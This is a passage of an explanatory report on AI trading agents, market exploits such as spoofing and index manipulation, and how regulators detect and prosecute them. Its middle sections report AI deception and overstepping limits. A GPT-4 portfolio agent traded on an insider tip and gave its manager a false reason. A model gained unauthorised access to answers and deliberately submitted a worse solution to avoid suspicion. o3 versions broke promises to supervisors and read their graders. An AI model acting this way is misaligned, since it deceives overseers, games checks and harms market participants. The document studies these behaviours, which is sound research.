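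The programs in the main experiments also use identical settings, but this was not essential. In the quiet market, Δ stayed between about 0.3 and 0.8 when the two forgetting rates differed by up to a factor of 100. Similarity could still make matters worse. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that learners trained on similar data may make the same errors, and that a market may not be able to absorb these even if it can absorb independent errors.

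A table of 46,500 values is also simple compared with the neural networks used in deep reinforcement learning. The closest deep-learning tests use a different task, in which several programs must each carry out a large order in the same asset. If two of them are selling, each sale lowers the price for both, so both may benefit from selling at different times. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) attributes better-than-competitive results in this setting to the agents' memory. That agrees with the first study, where coordination in the quiet market disappeared once the programs could no longer see the last price.

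High profits alone don't show that such agents are coordinating. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) therefore examines whether their learned policies respond to a deviation in a way that makes it unprofitable. It treats this response as what distinguishes collusive behavior from results that only look collusive. High profits that come from over-pruning would fail this test.

Deep-learning agents don't always share the gains. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making: Competition without Collusion* (2025), an agent with adjustable incentives took a dominant share of the market by adapting its quotes when it faced other profit-seeking agents. It reduced their rewards, though less than another type of agent did. Such dominance may also be bad for customers, but it doesn't involve a cartel.

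Trading programs have earned profits above the competitive level with both lookup tables and neural networks, and memory seems to contribute in both cases. The execution tests provide less evidence about over-pruning, because a program that must sell a fixed holding has no private news to underreact to.

### Evidence from real markets

People have coordinated in financial markets. Dou and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Christie and Schultz, who found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding half of the available price steps, which kept spreads wide. There is much less evidence that learned traders coordinate. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, remarked that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but this was an observation, not a published measurement.

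In the closest study that Dou and colleagues cite, Chen, Peng and Zhou (2024) found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from the sentiment of retail investors who trade on price patterns. This fits the model's account of who loses money, but it doesn't show that the strategies were coordinating, because a single program or several competing ones could exploit the same investors.

Goldstein says that limited data make empirical analysis difficult. To test for a price-trigger strategy, researchers would need to follow individual traders and check whether they become more aggressive after an unexplained price move. Over-pruning would be even harder to identify because the record would show no punishment. Researchers would have to know how much each firm knew about the asset and how much a competitive firm with the same information would have traded.

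## Trading agents built on language models

The simulated speculators in Dou and colleagues' study began training with no knowledge of markets, but a trading agent built on a language model starts with what the model has already learned. A language model is trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. To turn one into a trading agent, someone connects it to a brokerage account through software that describes the market to it in words and numbers and submits the orders it writes.

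### Knowing the trick in advance

A language model may not need trial and error to find an exploit, because its training text probably includes exchange rules, securities law and accounts of past scandals. If its owner asked how to profit from a market maker with Timber Hill's poorly designed pricing rule, a model trained on the Norwegian judgment could suggest the two day traders' tactic before placing any orders.

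A trading agent built on a language model could also recognise the tactic as possible manipulation and decline to use it. Byrd's spoofing learner couldn't do that, because nothing in its table of values represented the law.

Relying on text has drawbacks too. A language model that trusted the Direct Edge exchanges' inaccurate rules would have made the same mistake as human readers. Language models are also slow, usually taking a large fraction of a second or longer to write an order. A model therefore couldn't win a race for stale quotes by choosing each order itself, though it could write the code for a fast program.

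This prior knowledge makes experiments harder to interpret. A Q-learning program that spoofs must have found the sequence through reward, but a language model may be repeating something it has read. Its spoofing is therefore weaker evidence that learning programs discover exploits independently, though the origin of the idea hardly matters to the account's owner.

### An insider tip

In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a portfolio at an imaginary firm. The firm was doing badly, and the model was under pressure to improve its results. The model then received a tip about an unannounced merger, along with a warning that management disapproved of insider trading. In most runs GPT-4 bought the shares anyway and usually gave its manager a false reason, although nobody had told it to use the tip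 or to lie.

Insider trading profits from private information rather than a quirk of the market, so it isn't an exploit in the sense used here. But the demonstration showed that a model can know a rule and still break it.

Newer models have done similar things in tests that don't involve trading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The paper also reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

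Ordinary trading tasks have produced milder results. In *TradeGauntlet*, Claude models had legitimate tasks in a simulated market, and the only conduct alerts they triggered were for trading with their own orders. They received no insider tip, so their results aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's.

### A trader that controls what others read

A language model can also be one part of a larger trading program. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a reinforcement learning trader control of a language model that posted to a simulated social media feed. The simulator replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight shares and one index fund. It worked as follows:

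1. About every 30 seconds, the learner observed its holdings and recent snapshots of the order book. It then chose two numbers, one for how many shares to buy or sell and the other for how positive or negative to sound.
2. Software translated the second number into a phrase such as "extremely negative". The language model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, received this phrase and some recent orders, and wrote a post in the style of an opinionated stock analyst.
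3. The post joined a feed of other machine-written posts. About once a minute, a second program read a sample of the feed, classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, and traded on the assumption that the price would follow the prevailing mood.

The learner's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. The learner had no information about what its second number did. The language model wrote what the prompt asked for, without any information about the learner's holdings. When told to be very positive about Apple, it described a mixture of buying and selling as a sign that the price was about to soar. In another post, it accused unnamed traders of a pump-and-dump scheme.

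Byrd reports that the learner came to set the tone of its posts so that the second program's trades would help it. The evidence is the change in profit. These are averages across the nine assets, for one-hour sessions:

| | Learner | Program that reads the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Each trading without the other | $518 | $11 |
| Trading together, learner can't post | $533 | −$17 |
| Trading together, learner posts | $803 | −$20 |

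Posting raised the learner's average profit by about 50%, or $270 per session. The program it was supposedly misleading lost only about $2 more per session, and did better in five of the nine assets. Nearly all the extra money must therefore have come from the replayed Nasdaq orders. Those orders can't react to anything, so the learner may have used that program to nudge prices and then traded against the replayed orders.

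The improvement could also be due to chance. Profits varied widely between sessions, and if all 180 sessions in each experiment were independent, the improvement would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Comparing results for the same share on the same day might be more conclusive, but Byrd doesn't report this. The paper also doesn't show how the tone of the posts varied with the learner's holdings, which would be the most direct evidence of a pump-and-dump scheme.

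The learner was also tested on the hour of data it had trained on. When it traded alone, its average profit fell from $518 in the training hour to $20 in a later half-hour. The program that reads the feed never learns to discount it. Byrd suggests replacing that program with one that learns, to find out how much manipulation it takes before the new program ignores the feed.

The experiment is therefore at best weak evidence about profit. Its design also raises a more general problem, because whatever the language model had learned about securities law was of no use. The program that chose the tone had no such knowledge, and the model wrote the words without any information about the trades.

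### Does training make models seek reward?

A profit target might affect a language model differently if earlier training had already taught it to look for whatever earns a high score. Researchers call this tendency reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which is much the same as specification gaming. Byrd's spoofing learner is arguably a reward hacker, but it can't be a reward-seeker because it doesn't reason about reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave well. In one of Meinke's examples, a model could cheat on a programming test but doesn't, because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it.

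Good behavior alone therefore can't show whether a model is a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues instead varied what a model learned about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. They trained two copies of the model on invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while the company's leadership wanted double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy uses the quotation marks its grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the leadership.

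The method was applied to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed much less.

They then tried a more serious conflict, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

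| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Learning that it rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the behavior.

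A firm might train a model on profit and then instruct it to obey the law. If the model resembled the late version of o3, the instruction might influence it less than what it had learned about how its results are scored. Such a model could stay honest while it expected surveillance to catch manipulation, then start manipulating the market if it concluded that nobody was checking. In training, a reward-seeking model might also look for faults in the simulator, such as in its rules for filling orders, much as some versions of o3 searched for and read the scripts that graded them.

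Applying these findings to trading is an extrapolation, because Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty and limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The increase was clear in two of their four main coding tests and mixed in the other two. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find it. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every language model becomes a reward-seeker.

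Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. The framework could help a developer find out why training gives some models an unwanted trait, but the paper doesn't show that trading agents have one.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, offers the more specific hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, a program can solve each task either with a habit specific to that task or by reasoning about what will be rewarded, and it gets better at whichever approach it uses more. On a single task, the habit may improve fast enough to become the main approach. With many tasks, practice at reasoning about reward on one also helps on the others, so that approach can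 overtake the separate habits. The result depends on assumptions that the post calls unrealistic, including that improving at one approach never helps with the other.

If the hypothesis is right, a program trained only to trade Cisco shares is unlikely to be a reward-seeker. A general-purpose model that its developer has trained on thousands of unrelated tasks, and that somebody later connects to a brokerage account, is more likely to be one. The account's owner would have had no part in the training that produced the tendency.

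### Agents with real money

Customers of some brokerages can now connect AI agents to their accounts. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the American brokerage Robinhood began letting customers' AI agents trade shares on 27 May 2026 and added options soon afterwards. Another broker, Public, had started introducing its own version in March, and Coinbase and SoFi launched theirs in June. Robinhood classifies the agents as third-party tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit, and its customers accept all the risk of the agents' trades.

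On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about such products, with a deadline of 31 July. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether existing rules can apply to them at all. They were concerned that brokers could avoid their usual duties to investors by calling the agents third-party tools. The letter did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

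The lawmakers also raised the risk of herding, in which agents trained on similar data all make the same trades and amplify price swings. Herding could also create a new quirk in the environment. If thousands of customers connect the same few models, their agents may all respond the same way to a headline or post, and another trader could learn to trigger that response. The agents would then lose money because they are predictable, as Timber Hill's program did.

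Launch dates don't show how much money these agents trade. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that professional traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. The traders have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it agrees with what AFM reported in April.

There seems to be no documented case of a language-model agent finding an exploit and using it in a live market. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the brokers' tools are about six months old and a customer whose agent found a profitable quirk would have good reason to keep quiet. An exchange might not be able to tell from the orders alone whether the customer or the model thought of the tactic.

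## How regulators detect exploits and trace them

Investigators usually start with the orders, whether a person or an algorithm devised the tactic. In the earlier spoofing example, a trader sold 100 shares by briefly displaying an order to buy 4,000. A record of trades would show only an ordinary sale of 100 shares, so an investigator needs the full record of orders, including cancellations, to see the large one. That record must also link each order to an account, because otherwise the two orders could have come from unrelated traders. If the orders went to different exchanges, the exchanges' clocks must also agree. A clock that runs a tenth of a second fast could make the large order appear to come after the sale it was meant to bring about.

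### MIDAS and the consolidated audit trail

The SEC has two large systems for this work. The first, MIDAS, which it began using in 2013, collects the data feeds that exchanges sell to traders. Markets Media's *MayStreet to Provide Data for MIDAS* reports that it takes in about a billion records a day from 13 stock exchanges, with timestamps to the microsecond or finer. The SEC's *MIDAS* page says it also covers options and futures. Analysts use it to reconstruct events such as a sudden fall and recovery in one stock's price. An SEC official said in Markets Media's *SEC Has MIDAS Touch* that it mostly captures displayed orders and almost all trades. The feeds don't identify who sent an order, so MIDAS can show that somebody cancelled an order for 4,000 shares but not that the same person had just sold 100.

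The second system, the consolidated audit trail, follows each order for American shares and options from the broker to its cancellation or execution. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that regulators previously had to merge separate records from exchanges and brokers, which was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build the audit trail, and they finished it in July 2024. The trail recorded 154 trillion events that year, or about 600 billion per trading day.

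| | MIDAS | Consolidated audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed orders and cancellations | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden orders | Only when they trade | Yes |
| Link from an order to a customer | No | A code, but no name |
| Options | Yes | Yes |
| Futures | Yes | No |

The SEC has gradually let the exchanges remove customers' personal information from the audit trail. It exempted social security numbers in 2020, and by January 2026 it had also let them remove names, addresses and years of birth. An investigator who finds a suspicious pattern therefore has to ask the broker who the customer is, usually through an older system called electronic blue sheets.

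Clock error also limits the audit trail. Brokers' clocks may differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, so the trail can put events at two brokers in the wrong order if they happened less than 100 milliseconds apart. That is precise enough for many investigations, but the typical London race was decided by 5 to 10 microseconds. A regulator needs timestamps from a single exchange to study races.

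In 2016 the SEC expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million, and their budget for 2026 is about $156 million. A federal appeals court ruled against the way the exchanges and brokers shared the cost, according to *Request for the Commission to End Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) Fees* (2025), a letter from SIFMA, a securities industry trade association.

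In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it, and to fund it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data, and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027. The SEC's chairman had warned in August that the transition would probably last until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). The change would therefore do little for detection in the near term, though a future Congress could weaken the system by underfunding it.

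### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC ordered the audit trail partly because of the flash crash. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down about 4% when they dropped another 5% to 6% in minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, took nearly five months to publish their explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It gave this sequence, in New York time:

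1. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor, which the press identified as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts, then began selling to reduce their holdings, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.
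3. The price fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes to 2:45:28, when an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price recovered.
4. In the share market, many firms had stopped quoting. Some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

CME, which runs the E-mini market, objected to the emphasis on one seller. It said the seller's order made up less than 9% of the volume while it was being filled, and that more than half of the order was filled while prices were rising again. Neither the official report nor CME mentioned spoofing.

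### The Sarao case

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao at the request of the United States. Sarao traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors and the CFTC accused him of spoofing that market for years, including on the day of the crash.

Sarao had asked for changes to commercial trading software so that it would keep several very large sell orders in the book, a few price steps above the best offer. When the price moved, the program moved the orders too, so they stayed visible but rarely traded. The orders made it look as if many people wanted to sell. If Sarao sold 2,000 contracts and bought them back one price step lower, he made $25,000.

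According to the CFTC's complaint, the program ran for more than two hours on 6 May. Its orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times before cancelling them. Sarao made about $879,000 that day.

The case took five years partly because investigators first looked at records of completed trades, and Sarao's large orders almost never traded. The best-known early study of the crash, by Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues, used such records to sort traders into groups, so his tactic was practically invisible in it. The CFTC also had no routine feed of order messages. CME did have the orders, and on the day of the crash it wrote to Sarao about some he had placed before the market opened, but he kept trading.

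Liam Vaughan's book *Flash Crash* (2020) describes how the breakthrough came from a trader outside the CFTC, who noticed the pattern while studying a recording of that day's order book and reported it to the agency. Investigators then had to link the orders to Sarao and show what he had intended. His emails to the people who modified his software were important evidence because they described what he wanted the orders to do.

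Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He agreed to give up about $12.9 million in profits. In the CFTC's case, he also agreed to pay a penalty of about $25.7 million and never again trade on the markets it regulates. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British prison and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had not asked for more prison time, citing his help with other cases.

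His plea didn't settle how much he had contributed to the crash. In 2015 the CFTC's head of enforcement called him significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions behind it. But *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, by Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, examined the order messages and judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing could have caused the crash. The paper found the data consistent with the original explanation, a large sale in an already fragile market.

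The timing supports their view. Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. He had also used it on many other days without a crash. His orders may still have made the market more fragile by encouraging others to sell or discouraging them from buying. We can't measure this effect without knowing what those traders would have done if his orders hadn't been there.

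### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued an interim order accusing the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. Nobody denies that the trades took place, but SEBI and Jane Street disagree about how to interpret them, whereas regulators in the Sarao case eventually agreed on how to interpret the orders.

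The alleged scheme uses options, which are contracts whose value depends on the level of the index. Suppose a trader buys 1 billion rupees of bank shares in the morning, which raises the index by 1%. While the index is high, the trader takes options positions that gain as much from a fall as selling 7 billion rupees of the index would. In the afternoon the trader sells the shares, and the index falls back by 1%. The trader loses about 10 million rupees on the shares and gains about 70 million on the options.

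In its main example, SEBI says that Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees of bank shares and related futures on the morning of 17 January 2024 and built an options position 7.3 times as large. The firm lost about 616 million rupees on the shares and futures and made about 7.35 billion on the options. SEBI found a similar pattern on other days, and it alleged that on some days the firm traded heavily near the close to push the index in its favor. It estimated the unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees, which Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) converts to $503 million.

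The strategy became public after Jane Street sued a competitor, Millennium, and two former employees in New York in April 2024, accusing them of stealing it. Statements in court revealed that it involved Indian options and had earned about $1 billion in 2023. SEBI read press reports about the case and began to examine the firm's trading.

Jane Street says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage. Option prices can imply a different index level than share prices do, and a firm can profit from the gap while helping to close it. According to Deccan Chronicle, the firm's lawyer also told the tribunal hearing its appeal that index shares had risen while Jane Street was selling.

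The size of the options position is the strongest part of SEBI's case. An arbitrageur normally holds similar amounts on both sides, so that when the index moves, one side gains about what the other loses. With options worth 7.3 times the shares, most of the position was a bet that the index would fall. That doesn't prove manipulation, since a firm may arbitrage part of a position and have a separate, honest reason for the rest. Measuring how much Jane Street's purchases moved the index would help, but that requires the detailed order data that the two sides are now arguing about.

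SEBI's experience suggests that having the data isn't enough to detect an exploit. Jane Street says that two surveillance reports from late 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by a SEBI department, found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Both covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes SEBI's main example of alleged manipulation. If Jane Street has described them accurately, surveillance staff examined the same trading and reached the opposite conclusion. SEBI set up a new team in December 2024 after receiving a complaint.

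The case is still at an early stage. SEBI barred Jane Street from the market until it deposited the disputed sum. The firm made the deposit, but as of October 2026 it had not resumed trading in India. At a hearing that month, SEBI's lawyer said the investigation was continuing, that SEBI had issued no formal notice of charges and that the firm had still not replied to the interim order (VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026)). The firm's appeal concerns only access to documents. Jane Street wants order logs that identify its counterparties, and SEBI considers the identities irrelevant because it hasn't alleged collusion with them. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October (Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026)).

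SEBI has also looked for the pattern elsewhere. In September 2026 it acted against two related Indian entities that it accused of using futures trades to distort the prices of smaller shares and profit on options (The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026)). Investigators can recognise a scheme much more easily once they have seen a similar one.

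### How exploits come to light

Large, sudden losses bring the fastest response. The traders whose bots lost $25 million to the Peraire-Bueno brothers noticed at once, and prosecutors filed charges 13 months later. SEBI's interim order came almost 18 months after the trading it used as its main example. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the American law against spoofing, was indicted about three years after his trading, and charges against Sarao took five. These delays are probably shorter than is typical for exploits, because they don't include exploits that were never discovered.

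Many exploits, including most sniping and spoofing, cost each victim too little to notice. The kind of learned coordination that Dou and colleagues simulated would be even harder to spot, because it adds little to what other investors already lose.

Other traders can fill some of this gap. They watch the same market all day and may wonder why their trades have stopped making money. Haim Bodek and Mosaic Finance, for example, both complained about tactics they believed competitors were using. But competitors have an interest in the outcome, so their complaints are better grounds for starting an investigation than for reaching a conclusion. The CFTC and the SEC encourage tips by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in successful cases above $1 million.

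Lawsuits can reveal information that no outsider could have seen, but only as a side effect of the dispute. Jane Street sued over who owned a strategy, and the case would have revealed little if Jane Street and the firm it sued had settled before the first hearing.

A learned agent might make several of these routes less useful. An employee can report a scheme only after understanding it, and perhaps nobody at the firm will understand a tactic the agent has learned. There might also be no emails like Sarao's. Regulators would still have the order data and complaints from other traders. This is a prediction, because people designed the tactics in every case described here.

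### Why alerts miss new exploits

Surveillance alerts are usually based on past cases. After a spoofing case, for example, an exchange might search for accounts that repeatedly cancel large orders on one side of the book soon after trading on the other. This works well for repeated schemes, but a new exploit may have none of the features the alert measures.

Broader alerts would catch more exploits but overwhelm the staff. Suppose an exchange checks 10 million sequences of orders a day, 100 of which are spoofing, and its detector catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one honest sequence in 1,000. The detector would still produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about 1% of its alerts would be genuine. Exchanges therefore have good reason to keep their alerts narrow, even though narrow alerts depend more on past cases.

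Alerts that cover a single market can also miss manipulation that spans more than one. In SEBI's account of 17 January 2024, the share trades alone look like a buyer losing money, and the options trades alone look like a successful bet. The alleged manipulation appears only when the two are combined. Haque (2026), in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance*, reports that AI could help track abuse across instruments and venues.

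### Regulators' use of AI in late 2026

Several regulators are adopting AI tools for supervision. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has said that his agency is building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 4 December 2026) reported that agencies were using AI to monitor financial exposures and communications. European supervisors have similar ambitions, but their leaders also spoke of obstacles at a conference in Paris (Paperjam, *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*).

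Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is considering AI agents that would help its staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would still make the difficult judgments. The idea appears in a draft speech its chief executive prepared for October, described in EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026).

Help with reviewing cases could have shortened the Sarao investigation once the CFTC had the tip, but the CFTC would still have needed the tip. There seems to be no public case in which a regulator's AI was the first to find a new kind of exploit. A model trained on past cases can miss new kinds of exploit, much as a hand-written alert can. Byrd's recogniser, for instance, had to be trained on examples of spoofing.

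A regulator could instead search for unusual results, such as an account that makes large, steady profits while taking little risk. The regulator wouldn't need to know the tactic in advance, so the search might also catch exploits that a learned agent discovers. But skilled arbitrage produces the same results. Such a search would probably have flagged Jane Street's Indian options trading whether or not the firm was manipulating the index.

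## Intent and responsibility when a program finds the exploit

A trading agent that has learned to spoof could leave the same record of orders and cancellations as a human spoofer. American law might still treat the two differently, because its ban on spoofing depends on what somebody intended when the order was placed. European law depends mainly on the signal the order gives to other traders.

### The legal tests

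Congress banned spoofing on American futures exchanges in 2010. The statute defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". Knowingly breaking the ban is a felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance on these words, reckless, negligent or accidental trading isn't spoofing, and neither is cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. But a single order can be spoofing, as can an order that is partly filled, and the agency doesn't have to show that the trader meant to manipulate the price.

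The CFTC also has a wider rule against fraud and manipulation, Rule 180.1, which a person can break through recklessness alone. The agency follows earlier court cases in defining recklessness as carelessness so extreme that the person almost certainly realised what was happening. One provision next to the spoofing ban requires no particular state of mind. It forbids buying a contract for more than the lowest price on offer, or selling one for less than the highest bid, though the CFTC doesn't intend to pursue one-off accidents.

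No U.S. statute specifically covers spoofing in share markets, so authorities rely on general bans on fraud and manipulation. One of these, in the U.S. Code, covers trading that moves a price in order to make others buy or sell. The EU's main rule is in *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation.

| Rule | Operative words | State of mind required |
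|---|---|---|
| US futures, spoofing | "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" | Intent |
| US futures, fraud and manipulation | "intentionally or recklessly" | At least recklessness |
| US futures, trading at worse than the best price | "violates bids or offers" | None |
| US shares, manipulation | "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale" | Purpose |
| EU, misleading orders and trades | "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" | None stated |

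Under the EU rule, a misleading order counts as manipulation unless the person who placed it can show that they had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. The rule expressly covers cancellations and algorithmic strategies. Misleading statements in the media or online, by contrast, count only if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that they were false. A firm might therefore be responsible for its program's misleading orders but not for unexpected posts like those in Byrd's social media experiment. A separate EU directive requires member states to make serious manipulation a crime, but only when it is intentional.

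### How prosecutors proved Coscia's intent

Michael Coscia's trial was the first test of the American ban. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the appeal court's opinion, describes how he traded copper futures:

1. His program offered five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market price.
2. It then placed large buy orders at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750, which made demand seem to be rising, and somebody bought the five contracts.
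3. The program reversed the process. It bid $3.2750 for five contracts and placed orders to sell 184 contracts, first at $3.2770 and then at $3.2765.
4. Somebody sold it the five contracts, and it cancelled the large orders.

All this took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the gain was $62.50. Coscia repeated the process tens of thousands of times in various futures over about ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million.

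Coscia had commissioned two programs for this, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled large orders after a set time (usually some milliseconds), when part of a large order traded, or when the small order had traded completely. The last two triggers suggest that the large orders weren't meant to trade, since a trader who wants to buy 50 contracts doesn't normally withdraw because they have bought the first few, or because a separate sale of five has gone through.

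The trading record supported Park's testimony. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones did. Of his large orders, 0.57% stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. A compliance director at another exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly the same size and cancel them at the same rate, while Coscia's small and large orders had completely different cancellation rates.

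Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them. He also argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so there was no tangible difference between his intent and theirs. In November 2015 the jury convicted him on all twelve counts, six of spoofing and six of commodities fraud, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). The judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

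The appeal court upheld the conviction and sentence in August 2017. It distinguished Coscia's orders from legitimate ones that are often cancelled, such as an order that must trade in full immediately or not at all. The sender of that order wants it to trade, whereas Coscia meant to cancel his large orders from the start. The court also rejected his argument that the law was too vague, partly because the intent requirement limits prosecutors to charging people who a jury could find intended to cancel an order when they placed it.

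The fraud convictions also rested on intent. The court found Coscia's scheme deceitful because he planned to cancel the orders. The same court took a similar view in August 2025, when it rejected an appeal by three former JPMorgan traders who argued that spoofing wasn't fraud (Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*).

Coscia told the CFTC that he got the idea from watching the screen and noticing more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. A reinforcement learning program can learn the same pattern from its rewards. The evidence that convicted Coscia came from what he did next, when he explained the purpose to a programmer, Park, and had the cancellation rules written. A learned spoofer might have equally lopsided fill rates, but there would be no programmer like Park to testify about what anyone had asked for.

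### The case against a toolmaker

Park was a witness at Coscia's trial, but in February 2018 prosecutors charged another programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, over trades on two days in 2013 (Justice Department's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*). Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, had developed custom software for Navinder Sarao, the London trader accused of spoofing on the day of the flash crash. According to Perkins Coie (2019), a law firm, the case was the Justice Department's first spoofing-based prosecution of anyone other than a trader.

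Partway through the trial, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because there was no evidence of an agreement between him and Sarao (Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019)). The spoofing counts went to the jury on the theory that he had aided and abetted Sarao. The jurors split ten to two in favor of acquittal, and the government decided not to retry him. The court then dismissed those counts permanently, although the CFTC's civil case against Thakkar was still pending in September 2019 (FinanceFeeds' *Software developer accused of aiding spoofing scheme fails to secure summary judgment* (2019)).

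A hung jury sets no precedent, and Wired's *When Coding is Criminal* (2019) warned programmers to expect more prosecutions. But the case shows how hard it is to prove what a toolmaker knew, even when a customer ordered the tool and later pleaded guilty to spoofing with it. Somebody who sells a general learning program is further removed from the offence, because the program hasn't learned any tactic when it is sold.

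### A program trained only for profit

Suppose a firm has a developer train a program to trade futures. The reward is profit, the permitted actions include placing and cancelling orders of various sizes, and nobody mentions spoofing. The simulated market includes traders who react to the balance of buy and sell orders, and the program learns to mislead them. The firm then connects the program to an exchange through a broker. On the first day, the program places 1,000 large orders, and one trades. It also places 1,000 small orders on the opposite side, and 350 trade.

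The developer knew the reward and the list of actions but may never have examined which orders the program preferred, and that isn't an intent to cancel orders. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge only if a person believes that something is very probably true and takes steps to avoid confirming it. A developer who noticed the large orders in testing, guessed their purpose and stopped looking might meet that test, but one who never thought about spoofing doesn't.

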